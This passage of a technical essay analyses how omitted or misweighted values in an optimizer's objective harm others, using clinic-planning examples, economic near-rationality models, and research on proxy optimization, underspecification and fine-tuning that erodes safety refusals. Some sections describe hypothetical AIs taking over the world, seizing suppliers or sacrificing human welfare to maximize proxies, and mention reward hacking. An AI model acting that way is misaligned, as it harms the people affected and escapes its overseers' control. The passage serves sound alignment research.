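The cancellation fails when the errors are related to the omitted value. Suppose the planner estimates benefits by surveying patients in waiting rooms. People who gave up because the journey was too long never fill in the survey, so the estimates overstate the benefit of the clinic that is harder to reach. In a health service with 1,000 pairs of clinics, A may be harder to reach in half the pairs and B in the other half, so the errors average zero along the split. But every error moves staff toward the clinic with longer journeys. If patients initially lose 2 points for each step in that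 direction, every pair loses 20 points from the slope as well as 50 from the curvature. Patients lose 70,000 points in total instead of 50,000, while the own loss is 500 points in either case.

### When the omission is the error

So far, journeys have become worse as a side effect of the planner's mistake about the benefits of care. But leaving journeys out of the objective changes the choice even if the planner measures those benefits perfectly.

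Call the sum of care and journeys full welfare, and start from the plan where it is highest. The two slopes must cancel there. Suppose one more step toward A would add 0.1 points of care and cost 0.1 points in journeys. The curvatures are 0.01 for care and 1 for journeys, as before. A planner who counts only care keeps moving staff until care stops improving, which takes 10 steps. The results are

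- care: 0.1 × 10 − ½ × 0.01 × 10² = +0.5,
- journeys: −0.1 × 10 − ½ × 1 × 10² = −51.

The planner reports a gain of 0.5 points, but full welfare falls by 50.5. In general, if the omitted slope has size w at the full optimum, the reported gain is w²/(2k) and the loss of full welfare is (1 + c/k) times that gain.

When the error in slope was constant, the apparent gain equaled the true loss. Here the true loss is 101 times the apparent gain, because leaving out journeys removes their curvature as well as their slope. Full welfare has a curvature of 1.01 along the split, so it isn't flat in this direction. If the planner counted journeys but made a constant slope error of 0.1, the choice would move only a tenth of a step and full welfare would fall by 0.005 points.

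### How much a small correction recovers

*POTs* (Kulynych, Troncoso and colleagues, 2020) derives a related formula for digital services that harm people or places their designers did not consider. A housing platform, for example, might treat all its guests fairly and still disrupt the neighborhoods where they stay, because its objective covers only users.

The model makes generous assumptions about the provider. The provider wants both its own utility U and its estimate of social utility, B̂, to be high, though B̂ may differ from the true social utility B. The provider considers only options where neither U nor B̂ can rise without the other falling, and picks the one with the highest B̂. The externality is the difference in B between this choice and the one the provider would make if it knew B.

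To estimate how sensitive the externality is to the provider's mistake, an appendix replaces a small share ε of B̂ with B and asks how fast true social utility rises. It assumes that U, B and B̂ are smooth and strictly concave (they curve downward in every direction), and that the provider's choice nearly maximizes B̂. The rate is then approximately

bᵀM⁻¹b,

where b is the slope of B at the provider's choice and M is the negative of a weighted average of the Hessians of U and B̂. Apart from the factor of one half, this has the same form as the own loss, with the slope of true social utility in place of the gradient error.

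For a planner with no private interest, B̂ is care and B is full welfare. At the planner's choice, full welfare falls by 10.1 points per step and M is 0.01 along the split, so the rate is 10.1²/0.01, or about 10,200. Counting journeys at a thousandth of their true weight should therefore recover about 10 points, and the exact figure is 8.8. Counting them at a hundredth reduces the loss from 50.5 points to 12.4, because 1 percent of the journeys' curvature doubles the curvature of the planner's objective.

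The formula describes only the start of a correction. If we extended it to the true weight, it would predict a gain of 10,200 points, but only 50.5 are available.

Kulynych and colleagues conclude that the rate is at least proportional to the squared length of b, and that externalities therefore grow about quadratically with the error. That lower bound has to hold even in the steepest direction, where a correction recovers the least, so it may greatly understate the sensitivity in a flat direction. For the clinics, the same slope gives a rate a thousand times higher along the split than along the total. The assumption of strict concavity also rules out exactly flat directions.

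### Distance depends on the units

The distance a choice moves depends on the units, just as flatness does. The table compares counting both clinics' staff in people with counting B's staff in weekly hours instead, at 40 hours per person. It uses the earlier error of 0.1 along both the total and the split, and an omitted value that depends only on the split, with w = 0 and c = 1.

| | Both in people | A in people, B in hours |
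|---|---|---|
| Length of the displacement | 10 | 283 |
| Largest eigenvalue of H divided by the smallest | 1,000 | about 400,000 |
| Own loss | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Omitted loss | 50 | 50 |
| Largest ratio of omitted to own curvature | 100 | 100 |

To see why the last three rows don't change, write the old variables as x = Sy, where y holds the new ones and S is an invertible matrix. The Hessian H becomes SᵀHS and the gradient error g becomes Sᵀg. In the own loss, the factors of S cancel:

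½(Sᵀg)ᵀ(SᵀHS)⁻¹(Sᵀg) = ½gᵀH⁻¹g.

The ratio of curvatures works in the same way. Let C be the negative of the omitted value's Hessian. For a move v with no first-order effect, the omitted loss divided by the own loss is

vᵀCv / vᵀHv.

Its largest and smallest values are generalized eigenvalues, which are the numbers λ that solve Cv = λHv. If v solves this equation in the old units, S⁻¹v solves it in the new ones with the same λ. For the clinics, λ is 100 along the split and 0 along the total.

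We could choose units that make the planner's objective equally curved in every direction. The long, thin ellipse of near-optimal plans then becomes a circle, and no direction is flat. But moving staff from B to A still harms patients 100 times as much as the objective measures. In these units, that harm appears as high curvature of the omitted value along the split.

The ratio is therefore a better test than flatness alone, because flat directions are dangerous when the omitted value is much less flat there than the objective. If the omitted value had a curvature of 0.01 along the split and 10 along the total, the ratio would be 1 in every direction, and long moves along the split would be no more misleading than short moves along the total.

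The ratio doesn't cover the slope. Along a direction with own curvature k, an own loss of L allows a move of √(2L/k), which can lower the omitted value by as much as

|w|√(2L/k) + cL/k.

With L = 0.5 and the slope of 2 from the earlier table, this gives 20 + 50 = 70 points. Neither term depends on the choice of units. Both require estimates of w and c, so someone has to measure how journeys respond to changes in staffing even if the planner's objective ignores journeys.

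### Russell's unconstrained variables

The computer scientist Stuart Russell described a more extreme version of this problem in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). He wrote that a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables it controls "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and that the result may be highly undesirable if people care about one of those variables. He was commenting on Lanier's *The Myth Of AI* (2014), which argued that the mythology around AI does more harm than the algorithms.

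An optimizer does not necessarily change every variable its objective omits, because it has no reason to change one that is unconnected to the objective. The planner, for example, gains nothing by repainting the clinics' doors. The optimizer does have a reason to sacrifice an omitted variable when doing so improves something the objective counts, as when longer journeys make better care possible.

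Such pressure doesn't always lead to an extreme either. The planner who ignored journeys stopped after 10 steps because further steps would not have improved care. With the same initial slope of 0.1, the planner would empty clinic B only if the curvature of care were below about 0.0014. If the curvature were zero, care would improve by about 7 points, but full welfare would fall by 2,500 if the quadratic formula held that far.

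Two online posts question the remark for other reasons. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* considers a factory run by an AI that can make 10 widgets by conventional means, 15 by efficient ones, or vastly more by taking over the world. An AI that maximizes output would prefer to take over. An AI that aims for exactly 15 widgets seems to have much less reason to change anything else.

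But the post argues that a modest target isn't safe when output varies by chance. If the objective is −(v − 15)², where v is the number of widgets, its average value is

−variance of v − (average of v − 15)².

Even when average output is right, the AI can improve its score by reducing the variance, for example by building excess capacity or taking control of its suppliers. This is because any objective with a smooth peak curves downward around it, so random variation around the peak lowers the average score. If output has a standard deviation of 2 widgets, though, eliminating all variation adds only 4 to the score. Whether the AI would take drastic measures for so small a gain depends on whether the objective penalizes them, which it doesn't if it depends only on the number of widgets.

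*AGI is likely to be cautious* raises a different objection, that an AI with general abilities would know it doesn't fully understand the world and that an extreme, irreversible step might ruin its own plans. It would therefore tend to keep its options open and learn more first. But according to the post, this probably doesn't make human survival more likely, because such an AI might store people's DNA and treat their deaths as reversible.

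Commenters replied that gathering knowledge could require extreme measures, such as turning much of the Earth's resources into a telescope. Another commenter objected that the post hadn't shown why caution would be optimal. This kind of caution protects an omitted value only when a threat to that value also threatens the objective. A planner who isn't sure that A's building can hold 57 people may move fewer staff, but if the objective leaves out patients' journeys, uncertainty about those journeys won't change the plan.

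### Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives conditions under which leaving an attribute out of the objective eventually makes people worse off, however the optimizer proceeds. In its model, the world has L attributes, such as health or leisure, and people always prefer more of each. A resource constraint limits how much of them people can have at once, and each attribute has a floor below which it can't fall. A robot receives a proxy objective that rises with some of the attributes and ignores at least one. It then changes the world gradually until the proxy is as high as it can go.

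The first theorem covers the case where the world settles into a final state. In that state, every ignored attribute is at its floor. If one were above its floor, the robot could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute that the proxy counts, so the state would not be final.

An attribute at its floor isn't necessarily a disaster, because the floor may be high. The second theorem gives the conditions under which it is one. For any level of welfare u, however low, optimizing the proxy will eventually bring welfare down to u or below if the floor of an ignored attribute is low enough. This holds for every such proxy and every u if and only if, for each u, the possible states with welfare of at least u form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, this condition means that any large enough change to the world is either impossible or bad.

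The proof starts from the state with the highest proxy score among all possible states with welfare of at least u. From there, the robot can still make the same trade as before, lowering an ignored attribute a little to raise a counted one, which improves the score. The best state by the proxy therefore has welfare below u, and the robot must eventually push welfare below that level.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their model with a system that recommends online content. The designer values advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total welfare is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure than well-being.

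The squared constraint fits the model's assumptions only for positive values, so this example assumes that no attribute can fall below zero. If the system starts with revenue and engagement at 2 and the other two attributes at about 6.8, welfare is 17.6. As the system improves the proxy, welfare can rise to its maximum of 20, with every attribute at 5. But the proxy is still rising, so the system continues until revenue and engagement are both about 7.1 and the others are zero, which leaves welfare at 14.1, lower than at the start. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find the same rise and fall for every pair of attributes the proxy might include.

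Welfare falls because of diminishing returns. The return on an attribute is measured by its sensitivity, which is the slope of welfare in that attribute divided by the slope of the resource constraint in the same attribute. This is the welfare gained per additional unit of resources. In the example, sensitivity is 1/(2s) for an attribute at level s. When every attribute is at 5, an additional unit of resources adds the same welfare wherever it is used. When diversity is down to 1 and revenue is at 7, it adds seven times as much welfare in diversity as in revenue.

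The theorem can fail without diminishing returns. Suppose welfare is the sum of two attributes, and that sum can't exceed 10. A robot whose objective includes only the first attribute can keep converting the second into the first forever while welfare stays at 10. The omission need not do any harm because the two attributes are perfect substitutes.

The theorem also assumes that the robot keeps optimizing. It doesn't establish how soon welfare starts to fall or how far it falls by any given time, and where a floor is high, as in the content example, the total loss may be modest. The quadratic formulas give the size of the loss, but only near the optimum. In both the theorem and the formulas, the harm comes from an omitted value that gets worse at an increasing rate while the objective still improves.

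### What if the objective counts everything but weighs it wrongly?

*Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) examines when maximizing a proxy is harmful and argues that such cases are a problem for applying decision theory. According to Cross and colleagues, Neth considers Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model insightful but too narrow, because its proxies ignore some attributes completely. A proxy might instead respond to every attribute but be simpler than what people value.

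Cross and colleagues prove a result about proxies that include every attribute people value but trade the attributes off differently than people do. It concerns the Pareto frontier, the set of states where no attribute can increase without another decreasing. If the possible states are bounded, there is a proxy that rises with every attribute and is certain to bring welfare down to a level η or lower if and only if some state on the frontier has welfare of η or lower.

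For example, suppose people value 2a + b, where a and b can't be negative and a² + b² can't exceed 100. The best state has a = 8.9 and b = 4.5, for a welfare of 22.4. Maximizing the proxy a + 2b instead swaps the two amounts and gives a welfare of 17.9, a loss of 20 percent. The worst state on the frontier has a = 0 and b = 10, with a welfare of 10. By the theorem, maximizing some proxy leads to this state, even though that proxy also increases with a.

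In the paper's example, an AI runs a restaurant and cares about both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Some AIs with these goals would sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve more meals. So adding an omitted value to the objective doesn't guarantee that the optimizer will preserve any of it. The outcome depends on the curvature as well as the weight. In the clinic example, even 1 percent of the right weight prevented most of the loss, because journeys got worse at an increasing rate.

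Cross and colleagues note that these results show that harmful proxies exist, but not that training is likely to produce them. Estimating that likelihood would require a probability distribution over the objectives that training might produce, which their model lacks. If a proxy rises with every attribute, the optimizer ends on the frontier and so wastes no resources. Optimizing such a proxy can therefore reduce welfare to its lowest possible value only if the set of possible states is unusual, with the worst state for people also on the frontier.

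### Does more optimization make it worse?

An optimizer with little skill can't move far, even along a flat direction. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) build a theory around this point in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They note that most known examples of reward hacking, where an AI exploits a loophole in its objective, have been benign. They are concerned about far more capable systems that pursue a fixed objective defined only by outcomes.

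They define catastrophe using two baselines. The first is the best average welfare from a policy chosen without any knowledge of the environment or what people want. The second is the best average welfare from a policy optimized with full knowledge of the environment, but for a reward function unrelated to what people want. In the situations that concern them, the second baseline is much lower, and an outcome is catastrophic if its welfare falls below a threshold between the two.

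One of their examples is an AI that maintains the software for an electricity grid. If it acts at random, it may cause small disruptions, but even getting a code change accepted would take considerable skill. Under their conditions, a very capable AI avoids catastrophe only if its designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what people value. Limiting the AI's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and also produces valuable outcomes, much as the content system did the most good partway to its goal.

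That argument depends on conditions that a small local error may not meet. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes how the kind of error in a proxy can affect how well models selected for high proxy scores serve the true goal. If extreme errors become common enough relative to extreme successes, selecting for still higher scores stops helping, because those scores come mostly from error. If the errors are more extreme still, the selected models do worse on the true goal, on average, as selection becomes stricter.

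## Can an error that costs the decision maker little cost others a lot?

Yes, and this can happen even when the objective isn't flat. A small mistake near a smooth optimum barely affects the person who makes it, but it can affect others in proportion to its size. Since the 1980s, economists have used this difference to explain how small mistakes by firms and investors could seriously harm a whole economy.

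### The envelope theorem

Suppose a person chooses x to maximize U(x, a), where a stands for circumstances outside their control, such as the level of demand. Let x*(a) be the best choice and V(a) = U(x*(a), a) its value. A change in a affects V directly and also through the choice:

dV/da = ∂U/∂a + (∂U/∂x)(dx*/da).

The second term is zero because U is level in x at the optimum. This is the envelope theorem. When a changes by a small amount, the person's gain from adjusting their choice is therefore only second order, meaning proportional to the square of the change.

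If the best choice shifts by m and the person stays put, the own loss is ½km², where k is the curvature of U. If other people's welfare has slope s in the same choice, they lose about sm. The ratio of the two losses is

sm / ½km² = 2s/(km),

which grows without limit as the mistake shrinks. With k = 10 and s = 2, a mistake of 0.1 costs the person 0.05 points and others 0.2. A mistake of 0.01 costs the person 0.0005 points and others 0.02, so the ratio rises from 4 to 40. The arithmetic is the same as for patients' journeys, except that here the curvature is high.

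### A firm that keeps its old price

Mankiw (1985), in *Small Menu Costs and Large Business Cycles*, applied this reasoning to a monopoly that sets its price before it knows the level of demand. Changing the price later means paying to print new catalogs and inform the sales staff, an expense economists call a menu cost. If demand in money terms turns out 1 percent lower than expected, the firm's costs in money terms and its profit-maximizing price also fall by 1 percent.

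Suppose that sales fall by 2 percent for each 1 percent rise in price, and that a firm keeps its old price when a price 1 percent lower would maximize its profit. The firm loses only 0.01 percent of its profit, but its customers lose about 1 percent of their surplus, the difference between what the goods are worth to them and what they pay. If new catalogs cost 0.02 percent of profit, the firm won't print them, although the benefit to the firm and its customers together would be about 100 times the cost.

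Customers lose so much because a monopoly charges more than its goods cost to make. Each lost sale therefore destroys some surplus, even at the price that is best for the firm. If e is the elasticity of demand (the percentage fall in sales for a 1 percent rise in price) and δ is the error in the price as a fraction, the total loss divided by the firm's own loss is approximately

2/((e − 1)δ).

For a 1 percent contraction, this gives 200 when e is 2 and 22 when e is 10. Mankiw's exact figures are over 200 and 23.

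An unexpected rise in demand has the opposite effect. The old price is then too low for the firm but closer to the cost of production, so customers gain. Mankiw shows that an expansion reduces total surplus by no more than the menu cost and may increase it.

### When many firms keep their old prices

Also in 1985, George Akerlof and Janet Yellen published *A Near-Rational Model of the Business Cycle with Wage and Price Inertia* in the Quarterly Journal of Economics. Their model requires no menu cost. Some firms keep their prices and wages fixed after a change in the money supply, while the rest adjust. Firms pay more than the minimum needed to attract workers, because higher pay encourages effort. Unemployed people are therefore willing to take jobs at the going wage, and employment can rise without a rise in pay.

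Behavior is "near-rational" when it departs from the best choice but the person or firm loses very little by it. When the money supply changes, each firm that doesn't adjust loses an amount proportional to the square of the change, while employment changes in proportion to the change itself.

The following figures are illustrative, not Akerlof and Yellen's own, and come from a simplified version of this economy. Suppose the elasticity of demand is 3 and a 1 percent increase in labor raises output by 0.75 percent. A firm's best price relative to other firms' prices then rises by only a sixth of a percent for each 1 percent rise in real spending. The table shows the effects of a 5 percent increase in the money supply.

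| Share of firms that keep their prices | Rise in real spending | Profit lost by each of these firms |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3.3% | 0.20% |
| 50% | 4.3% | 0.08% |
| 100% | 5.0% | 0.03% |

When half the firms keep their prices, the other half raise theirs by only 1.4 percent, because they would lose too many customers to the inert firms if they raised them further. The average price therefore rises by 0.7 percent, and real spending rises by 4.3 percent. Employment rises by more than that, since each additional worker adds less output than the last. If money increases by 10 percent instead, real spending rises by 8.5 percent and each inert firm loses about 0.3 percent of its profit, four times as much as before.

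The table leaves out the loss from keeping wages fixed, which is also of second order.

The argument requires profit to be differentiable in the firm's own price. This fails under perfect competition, where a firm that charges slightly more than the market price loses all its customers, so even a tiny mistake causes a large loss. Competition also removes the first-order harm to others, because a lost sale destroys almost no surplus when the price equals the cost of one more unit.

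### Do booms and slumps cancel out?

Ball and Romer (1987), in *Are Prices Too Sticky?*, pointed out that these first-order effects change sign with the shock. Fixed prices make a fall in the money supply worse for people, but they turn a rise into a gain. If rises and falls are equally likely, the first-order effects average to zero, as the slope's effect on patients' journeys did when errors in both directions were equally likely.

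A second-order effect remains, because a firm that keeps its price fixed adds to the fluctuations in real spending, which hurt every other firm. Blanchard and Kiyotaki (1985) had already described such an effect of one firm's price on everyone else as an aggregate demand externality. In Ball and Romer's model, both this externality and the firm's own loss are proportional to the variance of the money supply, so the ratio of the total loss to the firm's own loss no longer grows as the shocks shrink.

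The ratio depends on the elasticity of demand and on the elasticity of labor supply, which measures how readily people work more when pay rises. In a case Ball and Romer consider plausible, firms charge 25 percent more than marginal cost, the labor supply elasticity is 1/4, and the ratio is only 1.4. With a markup of 100 percent and a labor supply elasticity of 1, the ratio is 4.5. It reaches 72 only if the labor supply elasticity rises to 10, which is far higher than most evidence supports.

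A markup of 100 percent corresponds to a demand elasticity of 2, for which Mankiw found a ratio of over 200. The two models differ in other ways, but much of the gap arises because Mankiw considers a single contraction, while Ball and Romer average over contractions and expansions. Mankiw's result therefore applies to a particular recession rather than to the value of preventing fluctuations in general, which is what Ball and Romer measure.

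### Independent and common errors

Errors can also cancel across people. Suppose 10,000 investors each misjudge a company's prospects, and their errors have the same standard deviation. If the errors are independent, the average error is typically a hundredth as large as one person's, because it shrinks with the square root of the number of people. If everyone makes the same error, the average error is as large as one person's. The investors' own losses are equally large in both cases, since each depends only on that investor's error.

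Akerlof and Yellen's firms all err in the same direction because they all fail to respond to the same change in money. If equal numbers of firms had set their prices 1 percent too high and 1 percent too low at random, the average price and employment would hardly have changed.

Even when the first-order effects cancel in total, some customers still pay more, and the second-order effects remain.

### Investors who learn from prices

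Shared errors can do far more damage when people learn from one another. *The Social Cost of Near-Rational Investment* (Hassan and Mertens, 2011) studies households that decide how much to invest in stocks. Each household has some very noisy private information about future productivity. The stock price combines everyone's information, so each household also learns from the price.

Suppose that all households are slightly too optimistic. They buy a little more stock, which raises the price. Other households can't tell whether the price rose because of an error or because someone had good news, so they become more optimistic too and raise the price further. If households give weight α to what the price reveals about the average expectation, this feedback multiplies the original error by 1/(1 − α). Households realize that prices contain such errors and rely on prices less, but then prices also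 convey less of the information that households have.

The independent part of each household's error has no effect on the price, because it averages out across a large population.

Even a tiny common error can destroy much of the information in the stock price. Suppose a hundred households would have to pool their private information to halve the variance of their forecasts. Without errors, the stock price would reveal future productivity exactly. According to Hassan and Mertens's formula, a common error with a standard deviation 1 percent as large as the productivity shock's leaves 68 percent of the original variance. An error a tenth as large still leaves 20 percent, so the information lost shrinks much more slowly than the error.

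A household gains almost nothing by removing its own error. The price it faces would be just as noisy, and the other households already allow for that noise as well as anyone can. By the envelope theorem, a small error in its own investment causes it only a second-order loss.

### How large is the social cost?

In the 2016 revision of their paper, Hassan and Mertens estimated a detailed model using US economic data and professional forecasts. The typical shared error about long-run productivity was only 0.09 percent of a typical shock, but learning from prices amplified it more than 500 times. The errors removed about half of the private information from asset prices.

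The social cost was 5.31 percent, measured as the permanent rise in consumption that a household would value as much as having all other households become fully rational. The private cost, measured the same way but for removing only the household's own errors, was 0.13 percent, about a fortieth as much.

Hassan and Mertens imposed 0.13 percent as an upper limit on the private cost in their estimation, and the estimate reached that limit. They chose it after reviewing 17 studies of how households respond to changes in income, which suggested that people tend to behave rationally when more than this is at stake. When they raised the limit from 0.01 to 0.37 percent, the social cost in the model rose only from 5.1 to 5.75 percent, so the ratio of social to private cost fell from about 510 to about 16.

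The social cost varies much more across models. In a 2014 revision, Hassan and Mertens reported social costs ranging from 3.59 to 69.71 percent, with a private cost of 0.01 percent. Most of the harm in that version came from a distortion in the long-run level of consumption. In the 2016 version, about four fifths of the harm came from the assumption that people dislike waiting to learn about their future consumption, even when they can't act on the information. When the model left out this dislike, the social cost was 1.06 percent.

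As Hassan and Mertens acknowledge, the model also leaves out a force that could reduce the harm. Noisy prices give investors a reason to gather more information, and their trades could then make prices more informative. The estimates still give good reason to think that errors shared by many investors can harm society much more than they harm each investor, but the size of the difference is very uncertain.

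### Small mistakes and flat directions

The envelope theorem implies that a small mistake causes only a small private loss, even when the objective is steep. Along a flat direction, the private loss can stay small even if the mistake is large, as when the planner moves 10 steps along the split.

High curvature can help keep prices fixed. In *Real Rigidities and the Non-Neutrality of Money* (1987), Ball and Romer derive a firm's loss from keeping its price after a shock. This loss is the squared change in the slope of the firm's objective divided by twice the curvature, which is again g²/(2k). With higher curvature, the firm's best price moves less, so the firm loses less by keeping its old price. The social cost doesn't change, because it comes from fluctuations in total spending. A larger difference between private and social cost therefore doesn't require a flat objective.

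The two mechanisms reinforce each other when people correct a mistake only if their own loss from it exceeds some fixed amount. Suppose the planner ignores any mistake that loses them 0.05 points or less. Patients at a nearby hospital, whom the planner's objective doesn't count, lose 2 points for each step the planner errs in either direction. Suppose also that 1,000 planners in different districts face the same situation.

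| | Total | Split |
|---|---|---|
| Curvature | 10 | 0.01 |
| Largest mistake the planner ignores | 0.1 | 3.2 |
| Own loss | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Loss to the hospital's patients | 0.2 | 6.3 |
| Loss to all 1,000 hospitals' patients, common error | 200 | 6,300 |
| Typical net effect on them, independent errors | 6.3 | 200 |

The last row assumes that each planner is equally likely to err in either direction, and that an error in the opposite direction would help the hospital's patients as much as the original error would hurt them.

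The planners' own losses add up to 50 points in every case. When the planners make a common error in the total, the hospitals' patients lose four times as much as the planners do. When the common error is in the split, the patients lose 126 times as much as the planners, because the planners tolerate mistakes 32 times as large. Making the planners more careful reduces the patients' loss only slowly, since cutting it to a tenth would require each planner to correct mistakes whose loss to the planner is a hundredth as large.

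## Do trained AI models change in ways their training objective does not register?

Two trained models can score the same on held-out data (examples not used in training) and still behave differently elsewhere. Machine-learning researchers call this underspecification because the data and the objective don't determine which of the equally good models training will produce. D'Amour and colleagues drew wide attention to the problem in 2020, and researchers have since found it in medicine and in language models.

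### Equal scores, different behavior

*Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) discusses medical imaging models that differ only in their random seed, which controls the random choices made during training. Such models can reach similar accuracy on held-out images but differ substantially on images unlike the training data.

The seed matters even when researchers compare models only on accuracy. Suppose a model's accuracy varies across seeds with a standard deviation of 1 point. The difference between two such models, each trained once, then has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points from the seeds alone. The difference must reach about 2.8 points to be significant at the usual 5 percent level, and a larger test set doesn't lower this threshold.

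Accuracy is also weak evidence that a model follows rules its users take for granted. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025), a case study of prostate cancer, examines risk models that violate what clinicians expect from experience. A clinician might expect, for example, that predicted risk never falls as a warning sign gets worse. A model can break this rule for a few patients without losing measurable accuracy.

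Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a narrower task, can make a language model lose other skills without lowering its score on that task. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and software tool use. They trained some versions to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning) and others by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each success. When both methods reached the same score on the new task, the models trained by imitation had lost much more of their earlier ability on unrelated tests.

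Shenfeld and his coauthors built a small version of the problem to find out what determines the loss. A network is shown a handwritten digit and must output any digit of the same parity, so for a 4 it may answer 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. Many patterns of answers are equally correct. Suppose the original network, shown a 4, answers "4" with probability 0.6 and each other even digit with probability 0.05. It can become perfectly accurate either by dropping the odd digits and keeping the relative probabilities of the even ones, or by answering "0" to every even digit. The KL divergence of the new answers from the old ones is 0.22 in the first case and 3.0 in the second.

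Reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the original model, because the network learns from answers it already gives. Shenfeld and his coauthors prove that, under suitable conditions, reinforcement learning converges to the correct policy closest to the original in KL divergence. Imitation learning can move the network toward any correct policy, even one far from the original, depending on the examples.

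They had also trained the network to recognize clothing, and measured how much of this skill it lost while it was trained on digits. The table shows how well measures of change predicted this forgetting. Each figure is the share of the variation in forgetting that a quadratic curve accounts for.

| Measure of change | Share explained |
|---|---|
| KL divergence of the original answers from the new ones | 0.96 |
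| KL divergence of the new answers from the original ones | 0.93 |
| Total variation distance between the answers | 0.80 |
| Change in weights, scaled by their effect on the old task | 0.58 |
| Change in internal activations | 0.55 |
| Sum of absolute changes in weights | 0.34 |

The measures in the first three rows cover only behavior on the digits, yet they predict the loss of a different skill better than changes inside the network do. Imitation also had the best result of all when its examples came from the pattern of answers closest to the original network's, which suggests that the pattern of answers matters more than the training method.

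The relationship is weaker in language models. Shenfeld and his coauthors report a figure of 0.71 for theirs. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) tested the claim across several models, methods and datasets and found a correlation of 0.52 between KL divergence and the loss of other skills, so a straight line would explain only about 27 percent of the variation. Reinforcement learning again caused less forgetting than imitation, but a larger KL divergence did not always come with more forgetting.

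### Flat in the weights or flat in behavior?

Training a neural network adjusts its parameters, called weights, to minimize a loss, which is the negative of an objective. A direction in the space of weights can be flat because the network behaves the same all along it, or because its behavior changes in ways that don't affect the loss. Moving the weights along a flat direction can harm people only in the second case.

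A network that multiplies its input by a and then by b, with a loss of ½(ab − 1)², is optimal whenever ab = 1. All such weights compute the same function, so raising a while lowering b to keep ab = 1 follows a flat direction, along which neither the loss nor the network's outputs change. The curvature in the other direction does change. The largest curvature is 2 at a = b = 1 but about 100 at a = 10 and b = 0.1, so the second network is far sharper by this measure even though it behaves identically.

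Dinh and colleagues showed in 2017 that rescaling a real network's weights can make a flat minimum look arbitrarily sharp without changing the network's outputs. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (2026) studies another example. A classifier usually gives each class a score and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function. Adding 5 to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, but the weights that produce the shifted scores can have a different flatness score. How often ordinary training produces large shifts of this kind is a separate empirical question.

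A model at a flatter minimum does not necessarily behave more reliably, even when the measure of flatness allows for rescaling. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, applied such measures to image classifiers trained with and without regularization (techniques that discourage a model from fitting noise). The regularized models usually ended at sharper minima, yet they tended to classify new images better, give more accurate confidence estimates, and make more consistent predictions across training runs. The pattern varied with the training conditions, and the experiments did not include language models.

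To measure behavior directly, we can ask how much the probabilities of a model's outputs change. If the weights move by a small vector Δ, the KL divergence of the original outputs from the new ones is approximately

½ΔᵀFΔ.

The Fisher matrix F is the average of ssᵀ over inputs and the original model's outputs for them, where s is the gradient of an output's log-probability with respect to the weights. F plays the same role for behavior as H does for an objective. Like the own loss, the approximate divergence doesn't depend on the choice of units.

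F depends on the inputs, so the same direction can be flat for one set of prompts and steep for another. For example, a change in weights may leave a model's answers to arithmetic questions the same but greatly change its answers to medical questions.

### How much can the weights of a language model move?

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, added random noise to the weights of several models and repeated standard tests. The scores did not change at all up to a certain amount of noise, then collapsed. They call the level region a basin and found that it grows with model size. For Qwen2.5-7B on a safety test, they concluded with 99 percent confidence that more than 90 percent of random directions stay within the basin at a noise level of 0.01.

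These tests mark each answer right or wrong. When Chen and his coauthors instead scored the probabilities that the models gave to answers, the basin disappeared and performance varied smoothly. Inside the basin, the models often constructed their sentences differently but reached the same correct answer, so their behavior changed while their score did not. Chen and his coauthors take this as a sign that coarse scoring alone does not explain the basin.

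Different skills can have basins of different sizes. The safety basin was as wide as the general-knowledge basin for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, but much narrower for the Mistral model tested. Random noise could therefore ruin the Mistral model's safety while its general-knowledge score stayed the same.

Random noise is a mild test, because even a short move in the worst direction destroyed every skill. Fine-tuning directions fell between these extremes. The direction from Qwen2.5-7B to its developer's later version looked much like a random one. The direction from fine-tuning on Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions and answers, had a narrower basin with steeper sides.

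### Why ordinary fine-tuning might erode safety training

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, but later fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken these refusals. A mathematical theory published in February 2026 is meant to explain why. It measures safety by the average log-probability the model gives to ideal responses, and it assumes that the safety-trained model already gives every response its ideal probability. The alignment loss, which is the drop in this measure after further training, is then exactly a KL divergence. For a small change in weights Δ, it is approximately ½ΔᵀFΔ, where F is the Fisher information matrix computed on safety-related prompts.

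On this account, a random change should be almost harmless. Suppose the weights move a distance r in a random direction. With n weights, each direction receives on average 1/n of the squared distance, so the average alignment loss is

r²/(2n) × (the sum of the eigenvalues of F).

Suppose a model has a billion weights, and its safety depends equally on 1,000 directions and on no others. Moving the weights in a random direction then causes, on average, a millionth of the loss caused by a move of the same size entirely within those 1,000 directions.

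Fine-tuning doesn't move the weights at random, though. The theory describes how training can start out harmlessly and still reach the sensitive directions, under three conditions:

- F has a small number of large eigenvalues, and the remaining eigenvalues add up to almost nothing.
- The first step of fine-tuning is nearly perpendicular to the sensitive directions, which are the eigenvectors with large eigenvalues.
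- The curvature of the fine-tuning loss bends the path of training toward the sensitive directions.

To see how the bending works, let q be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the starting weights and K its Hessian there. Training moves the weights downhill, and the gradient changes along the way. After a training time t (the learning rate times the number of steps), the move is approximately

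Δ = −tq + ½t²Kq.

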